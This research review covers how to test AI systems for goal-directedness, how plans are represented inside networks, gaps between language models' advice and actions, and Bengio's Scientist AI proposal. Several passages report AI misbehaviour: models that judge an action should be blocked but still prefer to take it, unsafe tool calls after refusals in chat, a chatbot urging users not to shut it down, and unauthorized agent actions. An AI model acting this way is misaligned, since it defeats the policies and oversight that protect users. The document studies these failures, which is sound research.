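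They tried the test on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device reacts only to the square in front of it and its own last move, while an agent has one of the balloons as its goal. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were hundreds of millions to one that it was a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were more than 900 to 1 that it was an agent. On another run, it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, and the odds were still nearly 100,000 to 1 that it was an agent. That balloon was so hard to reach that even a clumsy route there would be unlikely without a goal.

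For the car, suppose there is only one description of each kind: an agent that takes the cheapest road to its destination 90% of the time, and a device that turns left or right at random. If the car takes the cheapest road at one junction, the probability that it is an agent is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or 64%. After ten such junctions, the probability is 99.7%.

The same calculation works for printouts, since the test needs only a series of inputs and outputs. If the unplugged program prints the cheaper of two routes ten times in a row, the probability is again 99.7% that it has a goal, such as having the cheaper route on the screen, which counts as selection. To test whether it has the goal of getting drivers to G, an observer would have to include drivers who distrust the road through B, since a program with that goal would send them through A. If it prints S–B–G for ten such drivers, the probability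 that it has that goal falls to about one in ten million.

The result depends on which goals the observer considers. In one of Orseau and colleagues' runs, the triangle seemed to head for one balloon and then turned toward another. The device description explained this better when agents had to keep a single goal, but the agent description explained it far better once agents could occasionally change goals. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence and call the probability subjective.

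### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that agents are systems that would adapt their policy, meaning their rule for choosing actions, if their actions influenced the world in a different way. The paper argues against Orseau and colleagues' test using the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. Judged only by what it does, the rock looks like an excellent device for stopping water, and perhaps even like something that wants to stop water. But the rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent under the proposed definition.

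Their example is a mouse on a strip of three icy squares. It starts in the middle, moves the way it intends with probability 0.75, and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If an experimenter changes the 0.9 to 0.1, the probability of getting the cheese falls to 0.3 for going right and rises to 0.7 for going left. A mouse that has learned of the change will start going left.

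In general, let D be a choice and U a possible goal. The experimenter holds everything else fixed, changes how U comes about from u to u′, and checks whether

P(rule behind D | do(u)) ≠ P(rule behind D | do(u′)).

The word "do" means that the experimenter makes the change instead of waiting for it to happen. The rule must also still respond when U no longer affects anything else, which shows that U matters for its own sake. And it must stop responding when D no longer affects anything, which shows that the system was responding because of D's effects.

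Suppose someone crosses the wires in the car so that the command for B sends it to A. If the car detects that it keeps arriving in the wrong town and corrects its record of what each command does, it will change its commands and pass the test. If it can't correct the record, its rule for choosing commands never changes, so it fails, even if it eventually reaches G by searching again from wherever it ends up. So a system can be persistent without being an agent by this definition. Kenton and colleagues say the same about thermostats, because if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, an existing thermostat will keep switching it on in a cold room.

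For the unplugged program, the matching change would be in how people respond to its printouts. If drivers began staying at home when they saw the route through B, the program would still print S–B–G, so it fails. It does respond to changes on the map, and would print the route through A if the map's figure for the road from B to G rose from 2 to 9. But it would do that even with the screen off and nobody there to read the route, so it fails the last check. The map records the effects of driving but not of printing, so it has no place to enter the fact that nobody is reading.

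A program that uses the score if shown would pass, provided it learned how drivers react, because it would change its printout when their reactions changed. Kenton and colleagues suggest using their definition to distinguish goal-directed from incidental influence, which seems to be its best use for a reporting planner.

Some researchers proposed that a service recommending articles or videos should aim at the clicks *predicted* by a model of the user, not at actual clicks, so that it would gain nothing by changing the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues replied that whether this works depends on where the model came from. If engineers trained it on past users' reactions to recommendations, a change in how people react changes the predictions, and therefore the recommendations. The service would then be influencing people in a goal-directed way, even though its score doesn't include anyone's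 actual clicks.

### How well does a goal predict the choices?

One difficulty with Kenton and colleagues' method is that someone has to label certain variables as "mechanisms" beforehand. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, show that their algorithm finds an agent in one description of a mouse and none in another, although the two descriptions are essentially the same causal model. They also wanted a number in place of a yes or no. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), depends on how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a goal than by guessing at random:

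MEG = average of [log(probability predicted for the choice made) − log(1 / number of options)].

The prediction comes from a family of imaginary systems that pursue the goal with varying skill and are otherwise as random as possible. The measure uses the one that predicts best.

Suppose a mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction gives the direction of the cheese a probability of 0.8, so the average of the first term is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing between two directions gives log ½ = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

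At S, the car also has two options. If it always takes the road that leads to G more cheaply, it scores 0.69 with respect to a cheap arrival. (It would also score 0.69 if it always took the dearer road, because MacDermott and colleagues measure how unlikely a result is to be an accident. They mention a variant that makes such scores negative.)

They prove that a system always scores 0 for a goal it can't affect. So the unplugged program scores 0 for arrivals if nobody reads the printout. But if a driver follows every printout, the program affects where she goes, and it scores 0.69, the same as the car, by always printing the cheaper of two routes.

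The two cases would score differently if the readers varied more. Suppose that half the drivers distrust the road through B, the other half distrust the road through A, and each driver stays at home if the printed route uses the road they distrust. Suppose also that the program has data on which road each driver distrusts. A planner that prints S–B–G for everyone gets half of them to G, as random printing would, so it scores 0 with respect to arrivals. A program that prints the route each driver trusts scores 0.69.

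Another of their theorems is useful to anyone worried about manipulation. If a system can affect a result only through some intermediate step, it scores at least as high for that step as for the result. A printout can affect whether a driver reaches G only through what she decides after reading it. So if a reporting planner scores high for arrivals, it must score at least as high for its readers' decisions, which we can measure before their trips end.

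MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure on a 4-by-10 grid where wind sometimes pushes the agent toward a cliff. An agent that chose its moves at random a tenth of the time scored 2.4 with respect to the grid's rewards, and one that did so half the time scored 0.20. The researchers also made the task easier by enlarging the target area. Doing well at an easier task is weaker evidence of having aimed at it, and the score of an agent that played perfectly fell from 37.8 with one target square to 21.4 with two and 16.8 with three, though it rose slightly to 18.9 with four.

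As with the other behavioural test, the result depends on what the observer measures. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any system that always gives the same output for the same input gets the maximum score with respect to *its own outputs*. The route planner therefore gets the maximum score with respect to what it prints. They think, for the same reason, that we would learn little from measuring how goal-directed a language model is with respect to its own text. This is Shah's point about utility functions that fit any behaviour, and the remedy is to measure something other than the outputs.

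### Does it do its best?

A student who fails an exam may have lacked the ability or may not have tried. Researchers who equate goal-directedness with success can't tell which. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore define it as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their formula is

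GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result within its abilities − random result).

A model builds a tower 16 cm high. If random building would give 15 cm and the model's abilities would allow 17 cm, its GD is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5. A weak model that uses its abilities fully scores 1, even if its tower is short.

To find out what each model was capable of, they split larger tasks into parts and tested every part separately. The tasks involved three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. A model could measure a block as often as it liked, but the measurements had random errors of about 10%. It had to

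- build the highest possible tower from two blocks, after measuring them;
- say how to divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible;
- actually build those two towers, while the program replaced 20% of its actions with random ones and added a distracting passage from Wikipedia to 20% of its messages; and
- do all of this without knowing the heights in advance.

The researchers used each model's errors on the parts of a task to simulate, 10,000 times, how it would do on the whole task if it used its abilities fully. They tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks.

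Most of the models didn't make full use of their abilities. Most could estimate a height reasonably well when that was the whole task, but they often took too few measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored closest to the maximum, and Everitt and colleagues couldn't say for certain that they fell short of it. Encouraging the models in the prompt helped only somewhat.

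These results show that a model's success doesn't always match its effort, but they describe models that developers have long since replaced. Everitt and colleagues also excluded runs that a model failed to finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually around 100. Such failures were rare among the larger models, but a system that never finishes is arguably a good example of one that isn't using its abilities toward its goal.

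For the route planner, a random choice between the two routes costs 7.5 on average and the best choice costs 7. A program that can find both routes but prints the better one only three times in four has an average cost of 7.25, so its GD is 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5. The A* program from the worked example always prints the better one, so it scores 1 even though there is no car, just as a language model could get full marks for only describing how to divide the blocks. If the score counted arrivals at G and nobody read the printout, every program would get the same result, and the formula would give 0 divided by 0.

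### Where the tests disagree

The table shows each test's result for the original route planner, which has no model of its readers. The middle two columns cover a system that computes but doesn't act.

| Test | Prints, and nobody reads it | Prints, and a driver always obeys | Drives the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | A goal about the screen explains the printouts | So does a goal about the driver | Very probably an agent, after enough junctions |
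| Kenton and colleagues | Not an agent | Not an agent | An agent if it can learn what its commands do |
| MacDermott and colleagues, for cheap arrivals | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Everitt and colleagues | 1 for the printed route | 1 | 1 |

MacDermott and colleagues' measure and Kenton and colleagues' definition differ most sharply over the obedient driver. The measure gives the planner and the car the same score because, while the driver obeys, their choices are equally good for reaching G. The definition separates them because it covers what would happen if she stopped obeying. The planner would then go on printing S–B–G. The definition better answers whether the planner is *trying* to get her there, but it requires experiments on her reactions, while the measure needs only a record of choices and a model of what they lead to.

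Everitt and colleagues' test directly supports the identity claim, since a program that only prints a route can get the highest score. The test shows that such a program selects a route as well as it can, but not what the program would do to get the route driven.

Several of these answers change if the system includes the people who built it. A thermostat isn't an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition, but a thermostat together with its designers is, because they would have built it differently for a different heater. Similarly, the route planner's programmers might rewrite it if they heard that drivers had stopped trusting the road through B. The planner and its programmers would then be an agent that aims at arrivals, even though the planner alone has no such aim. Kenton and colleagues think that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.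 This seems right, and is a reason to ask who maintains a planner and what they reward.

They give a smaller example with a thermometer. If we describe the blueprint, the thermometer and whether its readings are correct, the blueprint counts as the decision and correctness as its goal. If we leave out the blueprint, the thermometer itself counts as the decision. If we leave out correctness instead, the goal is to produce that kind of thermometer.

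Drawing an agent's boundary too narrowly can also hide a goal. In a common design for learning systems, a "critic" predicts how much reward each action will bring, and an "actor" chooses actions based on those predictions. The critic's only aim is to predict reward accurately, so someone who treated only the critic as an agent would conclude that the system isn't trying to affect the world. Kenton and colleagues say this would be a mistake, because the actor and critic together are trying to affect both the world and the reward.

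A planner with an obedient driver resembles that pair. This is the strongest support these tests give the identity claim, but it applies to the planner and driver together, not to the planner alone.

### Plans inside a Sokoban network

All four tests examine a system from the outside. MacDermott and colleagues thought that examining the inside of a network might have advantages, although the methods were still at an early stage. The route planner stores its plan in memory under a label, so nobody has to search for it. A neural network trained with rewards is a set of numbers, and nobody wrote a planner into it. It may have learned to plan anyway, or it may have learned a large collection of rules of thumb.

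Researchers have studied planning in trained networks using Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player walks around a small warehouse and pushes boxes onto marked targets. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into the wrong corner stays there and the puzzle is lost. Guez and colleagues (2019) introduced a network that plays Sokoban well without an explicit world model. It goes through several rounds of internal computation before every move, and they found that these rounds improve its play. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found that the network does better with extra time to compute. Both results suggest planning, but other mechanisms could produce the same behaviour.

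In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked inside a network of this design. By their definition, a system plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. Their network had three layers and went through three rounds of computation per move. They trained it for 250 million moves on 8-by-8 boards with four boxes and four targets.

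Bush and colleagues looked for plans using linear probes. A probe is a simple program that learns to read one particular fact from the numbers inside a network. For each square of the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. The smallest probes read only the part of the network that corresponds to that square, and had 160 adjustable numbers, too few to work out a solution on their own. The probes were trained on 3,000 games and tested on 1,000 others.

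The probes predicted the future moves far better than similar probes that were given the board instead of the network's internal activity. This comparison matters because a powerful enough probe could solve the puzzle on its own, and its accuracy would then not be evidence about the network. Larger probes, which were also given the neighbouring squares, did only slightly better, so the network seems to store its plan for each square at the matching position inside the network.

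When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' outputs on the board as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, though often with flaws such as a missing arrow. The paths changed as the network computed. In one example, the network began with a short route for a box, then replaced it with a longer one because the short route was blocked. In others, it extended paths forward from a box, backward from a target, or in several places at once. A* on the map with four towns works only forward from S, whereas a search from both ends would start from S and G together and meet in the middle.

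The network searches, and it is probably an optimizer even in Hubinger and colleagues' narrow sense of the word. It also executes its plans, and its planning can't be disconnected from its acting because the layers that hold the plan also produce the moves. Karnofsky's proposal had trouble with this situation, where nobody wrote the boundary between calculating and acting. The probes partly restore that boundary, since someone could use them to read the plan before the network moves and stop it if the plan led somewhere bad.

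By Kenton and colleagues' definition, though, the network is probably not an agent. They say that a trained network will generally not adapt if its actions start to have different effects, and that the agent is the whole training process. If someone swapped the controls for left and right, the Sokoban network would presumably keep pushing boxes the wrong way. Yet it seems odd to deny that a system that forms, checks and carries out a plan is pursuing anything. The definition is better suited to finding out where a system's aims come from than to deciding whether it is currently pursuing one.

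### Changing a plan to see whether it matters

A successful probe shows that the network contains information about its future moves, but not that it uses this information to choose them. Suppose a car has the route S–B–G in its memory, but its steering simply follows the vehicle in front, which happens to be going to B. Anyone who reads the memory can predict the next turn, even though the stored route has no effect on it. We could detect this by replacing the stored route with S–A–G. A car guided by its stored route would then turn toward A, but this one would still follow the other vehicle to B.

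Bush and colleagues did this to their network by altering the numbers that represent the plan. They could steer the network into forming and carrying out plans they had chosen. They also found that the plans appear during training at the same time as the ability to benefit from extra computation. The intervention is the stronger evidence, since two abilities can develop together without one causing the other.

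It matters that the network *carried out* the new plan, and didn't just change its behaviour. In the earlier chess example, the program's estimate for Black's best reply to the knight move is −2, so it plays the rook. If we change that −2 to +2, it plays the knight. Altering Black's plan changes what the program does, but the program isn't carrying out Black's plan. An intervention shows that a plan affects behaviour, but we have to look at the direction of the effect to tell whether the system is following the plan or guarding against it.

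In 2024, Jenner and colleagues studied a chess network that chooses a move without running a search program like minimax. They found that it represents later moves in its best line of play, and that disturbing these representations interferes with its choice of the current move. In 2025, Anthropic reported that one of its language models, when writing a rhyming couplet, picks possible rhyme words before it starts the second line. When the researchers suppressed the chosen word inside the network, the model ended the line with a different word.

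The rhyming model is the closest of these to a reporting planner, since all it does is write. Its plan to end a line with a certain word guides its writing, so it is pursuing that small goal in the sense of execution. But a plan *for* writing is different from a plan that the writing *describes*. If someone asks the same model how to get to G, it may decide in advance to finish its sentence with "through B", and an experiment might show that this decision guides the sentence. The experiment would not show that the model is trying to get anyone to G. (Models that act for themselves can also state a good plan and then not follow it.)

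*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural tests with an examination of the agent's internal representations. The behavioural tests, which came first, changed the agent's surroundings in controlled ways and gave it tasks with several goals. The agent coped well with changes that left a task equally difficult, and with goals that were only steps toward another goal. But harder tasks affected its behaviour, and so did irrelevant things that looked like goals. The paper notes that consistent failure may reflect a lack of ability rather than a lack of goal-directedness, the problem that Everitt and colleagues tried to solve with their separate subtasks.

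They then used probes to look for information about the goal inside the agent, both before and after it had reasoned about what to do. If the information is there beforehand, the agent isn't simply making up a goal as it writes. Showing that the goal guides the agent would also require changing what the network represents and seeing where it goes, as Bush and colleagues did in Sokoban.

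## Advisers and agents built from the same models (2023 to 2026)

A language model produces text, and the program around it determines what the text does. Suppose that someone gives a model the map with four towns and asks for the cheapest route to G. If the program displays the answer, "S–B–G", the model and the program together make up a reporting planner. To build an agent from the same model, an engineer writes a loop:

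1. The program sends the model the goal, a list of tools such as `drive(town)`, and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The model replies with a request to use a tool, such as `drive(B)`.
3. The program drives the car to B and adds the result to the record, perhaps that the road from B to G is closed.
4. The program sends the longer record back to the model. It repeats the process until the model replies that it has finished or the permitted steps run out.

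This is Tallinn's master program of 2011 with a language model as the tool. An engineer can still change Karnofsky's second step by replacing the line that drives the car with one that prints "drive to B". But the first step, which his tool and his agent shared, may now differ between the two versions. A* does the same calculation with or without a car, whereas a language model's reply depends on everything in its prompt, which in the loop includes the tools and the results of earlier steps. So the same model might produce a different plan when it acts than when it advises.

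Training also links the two uses. If engineers run the loop many times and adjust the model to make successful runs more likely, its advice may change too, because the same model answers questions. The change would depend on what the engineers count as success. If they reward the car's arrivals, the model learns which plans work when a program carries them out. If they reward it when human readers take its advice and arrive, they are training it to use the score if it is shown.

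*From Plan to Action* (Hirzel and Jabbarvand, 2026) examined 21,120 runs by programming agents built on four language models, under eight variations of the plan the agents were supposed to follow. Without a plan, the agents used routines learned in training, which were often incomplete. They did worse with a poor plan than with no plan. Adding early steps to a plan, even relevant ones, could also worsen results if the steps didn't fit the model's own way of solving problems. These agents were all acting, so the runs don't show whether the same routines affect a model's advice.

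### Working out the right action and taking another

Even in a single reply, a model can identify the best action and then take a different one. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested Google's Gemma 2 models on a simple game. The player has 50 presses to collect as much reward as possible from several buttons, each of which gives random rewards with its own average. Pressing only the button that has done best so far is risky, because an untried one may be better. A standard method called UCB (upper confidence bound) scores each button by its average reward so far plus a bonus that is larger the less the button has been tried.

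In the paper's example, red has given a reward of 0.5, green 0.3 and 0.24, blue 0.1, and orange −0.5, and nobody has pressed yellow. UCB presses yellow because it tries every button at least once, while a greedy player presses red.

Schmied and colleagues asked the largest model, with 27 billion adjustable numbers, to write out the UCB calculation and then act on it. They ran 64 copies of the game. The model's calculation picked out the right button 87% of the time. But after a correct calculation, it took the greedy action 58% of the time and the best one only 21% of the time. (The paper's introduction puts the greedy share at 64%.)

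This result counts against the identity claim if pursuing a goal means executing the plan, because the model had calculated the answer in its own text and could have acted on it, but did something else. It was arguably still pursuing reward, since pressing red is also a way to collect reward, though a worse one.

The researchers then trained the two smaller models on the rewards the models earned. After this training, the models' rewards were closer to those of the best possible play, and the smallest model tried 12% more of the buttons. Schmied and colleagues conclude that such training narrows the gap between knowing and doing. If that holds for larger models, engineers who train on results will tend to produce systems whose plans and actions agree, which is roughly what Soares expected of systems that finish long tasks.

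A longer plan gives an agent more chances to depart from it. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, gave three models tasks from four sets: two on web browsing, one on fixing software, and one called ALFWorld on household chores in a simulation. Each model worked under three different programs with the same possible actions:

- a plain loop with no plan;
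- the same loop, with a plan that the model had written beforehand included in the prompt; and
- a program that made the model's chosen kind of plan control the order of the work.

Under the second program, 12% to 68% of runs carried out every checkable step in the stated order, depending on the model and the tasks. Models followed long plans least often. On ALFWorld, one model followed about half of its plans with four or five steps, 5% of those with six or seven, and none of the longer ones.

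An agent that departs from its plan may just be reacting sensibly to what it finds, as Dana did when he saw that the elevator was on another floor. But the third program raised success on ALFWorld from 48% to 92%, and on the software tasks from 36% to 44%, so many of the departures were probably mistakes. (Some of the gain on ALFWorld may have another cause. The method that worked best there carried out several plans and kept the most promising run.)

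In Bratman's terms, the plan in the prompt was a recipe the agent knew, and the plain loop did little to turn it into a commitment. The third program supplied some of that commitment from outside the model. A system can therefore be made much better at sticking to its plans without changing the planner.

Researchers have found similar gaps between what a model represents and what it does. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, studied games with incomplete information. A model's internal estimate of the hidden facts was more accurate than its verbal reports, but it influenced the model's moves less than an estimate written into the prompt did. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a gap between beliefs and actions in a grid world where the researchers knew the best action in every position.

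### One task, two roles

To measure the effect of the role, researchers would have to give one model the same task as adviser and as actor, and change nothing else. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done exactly this. The closest is *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), which compares how ten models judge a proposed action with what they do when given the task themselves.

Each scenario contains an instruction, some context and one possible action. In one, a user asks the model to clean up generated files in a downloads folder, and the action is to delete an image permanently. In the first setting, the model sees the action and chooses whether to take it, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. In the second, it gets the instruction and up to three turns with 15 simulated tools, and must choose an action itself. It can always ask the user a question.

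All ten models asked for permission less often when acting than when judging. Over 48 scenarios, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask in 47.5% of its judgments but ended only 4.2% of its own attempts with a question. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the figures were 40.0% and 6.7%. Someone who had tested these models only as judges would have expected them to act much more cautiously than they did.

The role may not be the cause, because the acting model also didn't see the proposed action, had to answer in a different format, and read nothing about permission. When Pochampally put the same judgments to the models in five equivalent formats, the share of cases in which a model chose to act varied by 52.5 percentage points for one model, though by only 4.2 for another. Inability to follow rules is an unlikely explanation, since three of the models decided correctly in at least 97% of cases when they were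 given a written rule for what to do.

Each model took the proposed action more often in the scenarios where it more often judged that it should act. But differences between models' judgments didn't carry over to their actions, so a model that looks more cautious than others as an adviser may not be more cautious as an agent.

In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared more similar versions of the two roles and examined the models' internals. They gave three openly available models scenarios in which a tool would work but a stated policy forbade using it. In one role, the model judged the action by answering "allow" or "block". In the other, it chose among possible next actions. Some models judged that an action should be blocked and still preferred to take it.

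Chen and colleagues tested whether this happens because the model no longer represents the policy internally when it has to choose. They trained a probe on the model's internal activity while it was judging, then applied the probe while it was choosing. The probe could still distinguish safe actions from unsafe ones, with some errors. So the information was still present, but this result didn't show whether it affected the choice.

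The researchers therefore altered the models' internal activity to push the judgment toward "block". This changed the judgment but barely affected which action the models preferred. At one standard strength, it shifted that preference only 1.0% to 3.6% as much as a change designed to alter the action directly. In one model, the preference shifted strongly when the researchers let the written verdict change from "allow" to "block", so writing a judgment down may influence a model more than representing it internally. The experiment measured preference by the probability the model gave each action, and no program carried the actions out.

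Given these results, defenders of the identity claim can't assume that a model has the same aims when it describes a plan as when it carries one out, because the parts of the model that control the two may overlap only partly. People reassured by a model's sensible advice also can't assume that it will act sensibly. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) found that five models often made unsafe tool calls in response to harmful requests that they had refused in chat.

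A cleaner experiment would keep the loop and the whole prompt, including the tools, and change only one sentence, which would say either that a person will read each proposed step or that a program will execute it. If the model proposed different steps, its belief that it was acting would have caused the difference. Pochampally recommends a more modest version that varies the proposed action, the format and the mention of permission one at a time.

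### Bengio's Scientist AI

If a loop can turn an adviser into an agent, and training on results may change its advice, a designer who wants only an adviser might start with a different kind of model. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose one, which they call Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They accept that powerful agents could escape human control, and want a system that explains the world without trying to change it.

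The proposed system has two parts. One generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions. Its output is a probability. In symbols,

P(answer | question, data) = the sum, over all theories, of P(answer | theory, question) × P(theory | data).

Suppose someone asks the system whether the road from B to G will be open tomorrow. The system assigns probability 0.8 to the theory that the bridge on that road is sound and 0.2 to the theory that it is damaged. The road will be open with probability 0.95 if the bridge is sound and 0.1 if it is damaged, so the answer is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.78. Because the system doesn't need to settle on one theory, it should be less likely to be confidently wrong.

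Scientist AI's calculation doesn't score outcomes by how good they are. It most resembles the two-line program that Karnofsky emailed to Tallinn. Scientist AI averages over many theories, as AIXI does, but it doesn't then choose the output with the highest expected reward. If Scientist AI only answers such questions, it isn't pursuing a goal in the world, even in the sense of selection.

Bengio and colleagues also expect the predictor to help design experiments and to act as a guardrail for other AI systems. The guardrail would estimate the probability that an agent's next action will cause harm, and a program would block the action if the estimate exceeded a limit set by people, such as 1%. Both uses need something that compares options or acts on the predictor's answer. For the guardrail, the program does this by applying a fixed rule, so the predictor itself still needs no preference about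 what the agent does.

It is harder to stop a very capable predictor from acquiring goals during training. Bengio and colleagues propose several safeguards. The first is a training objective that doesn't depend on the system's interactions with the real world, so the system can't improve its score by changing events. This removes the feedback that led the machine in the boom-and-slump example to predict B every time.

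Bengio and colleagues also want a training objective with a single best solution, which is to give the correct probabilities. If a predictor with a hidden aim could score as well as an honest one, training might produce either. With only one best solution, and enough computing power to get close to it, the dishonest predictor should score worse. On this argument, more computing power makes the system safer, whereas they cite evidence that it makes current systems more likely to deceive.

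The guarantee applies only in the limit, though. A real neural network would only approximate the best solution, and a small error on a question about a dangerous plan could matter a great deal. The argument gives a good reason to prefer this objective to one that rewards results, but it doesn't show how close to the ideal a system must be for people to rely on it.

To deal with answers that influence what they predict, the system can answer as though it didn't exist or had no effect on the rest of the world. An election forecast would then describe how the election would go without the forecast. The counterfactual oracle of 2017 used the same idea. Both have the same drawback when a user wants to know what will happen after she takes the advice, because the answer leaves out the advice's effects.

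Finally, Scientist AI should explain what people write instead of imitating it. A model trained to imitate people may learn to write "I never received your letter" because people often write that, whether or not it is true. A model trained to explain the sentence would assign one probability to the letter having been lost and another to the writer lying. Bengio and colleagues think a system could understand dangerous agents and predict their actions in this way without becoming one. The chess program's model of Black is a much less detailed example.

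Some older objections to tools also apply here. In a 2023 forum discussion, the commenter RobertM argued that if a system is better than people at making plans that affect the world, it hardly matters whether it can act. On this view, the danger comes from answers that let someone steer the future toward a narrow target. RobertM also quoted Gwern's objection that people check a tool's answers less as they come to trust it. Gwern warned in the same passage that planning inside a tool could itself be dangerous, and thought this more plausible after seeing how well the language model GPT-3, trained only on text, could play the part of an agent.

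Scientist AI is designed to explain instead of imitate, which is the reply to Gwern's last point. RobertM's objection is harder to answer because it doesn't depend on Scientist AI having goals, and Bengio and colleagues largely concede it. They write that someone could turn their system into an agent by asking it what to do to achieve a goal, such as building a weapon, and continually feeding back the results, as in the loop from the beginning of this section. They propose to prevent this with guardrails, security around the system, and laws, so the non-agentic design protects people from aims the model might develop by accident but not from those of its users.

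### The expectation of 2012

In 2012, Karnofsky wrote that tool AI "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work". In April 2023, Ben_West asked in *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* how this view had held up against Yudkowsky's reply and Gwern's prediction that agents would win out over tools. At the time, people had in mind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which mostly answered questions.

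Commenters disagreed about what to conclude from the chatbots. JP Addison thought both sides had been fairly wrong, because AI had become more general than Karnofsky's side expected but was "extremely non-agentic". This surprised him, as he had thought such general ability would require agency. Someone objected that these models predict people, who are quite agentic, and that a chatbot called Sydney had tried to talk users out of shutting it down. Addison replied that GPT-4 had needed a lot of coaxing in tests to do things that even a rudimentary agent should do. RobertM considered the whole distinction confused.

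On the forum's sister site, a commenter on *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* credited Karnofsky with roughly foreseeing such systems so early. But the commenter thought Gwern's prediction was proving more accurate, because people were turning the models into agents as fast as they could for economic reasons.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, thought development was heading toward agents unless people coordinated to prevent it. He would consider himself very wrong if, after five more years, the most advanced systems were still basically autocomplete, unable to learn as they went or to carry out long series of steps without a person, and a coordinated slowdown was not the reason.

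The five years end in April 2028, but that outcome is already very unlikely. The agents that Hirzel and Jabbarvand studied work on software by taking actions and reading the results, without a person approving each step. Pochampally describes agents that send emails, place orders and edit calendars for a user. Bengio and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that the leading AI companies were concentrating on agents that could plan and act across almost all tasks. Karnofsky was wrong when he told Tallinn that people would have little reason to connect a planner to something that executes its plans.

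Karnofsky was right that a general-purpose model can work out plans on an enormous range of subjects and only display them, which some of his critics had called conceptually impossible. Addison pointed out that Karnofsky's post had mainly argued that AI doesn't *have* to be an agent, and thought that the world of 2023 fitted this well. It is much harder to say whether tools or agents are now the default, since the same model can give advice and place orders. A fairer measure than counting products or models would be how much of the work people give to AI ends in a displayed answer and how much in an executed action.

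Agents' success over advisers in the market would support Gwern's economic argument, not the identity claim. AI agents took unauthorized actions in several incidents in 2026, but those systems were built to execute plans, so the incidents don't show what a planner that only reports its plans would do.

Users seem to care whether an AI advises them or acts for them. In an experiment reported in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), people could choose an AI adviser for each of six tasks or decline to use one. They were significantly more likely to decline when the AI would act for them than when it would only give advice on the same task.
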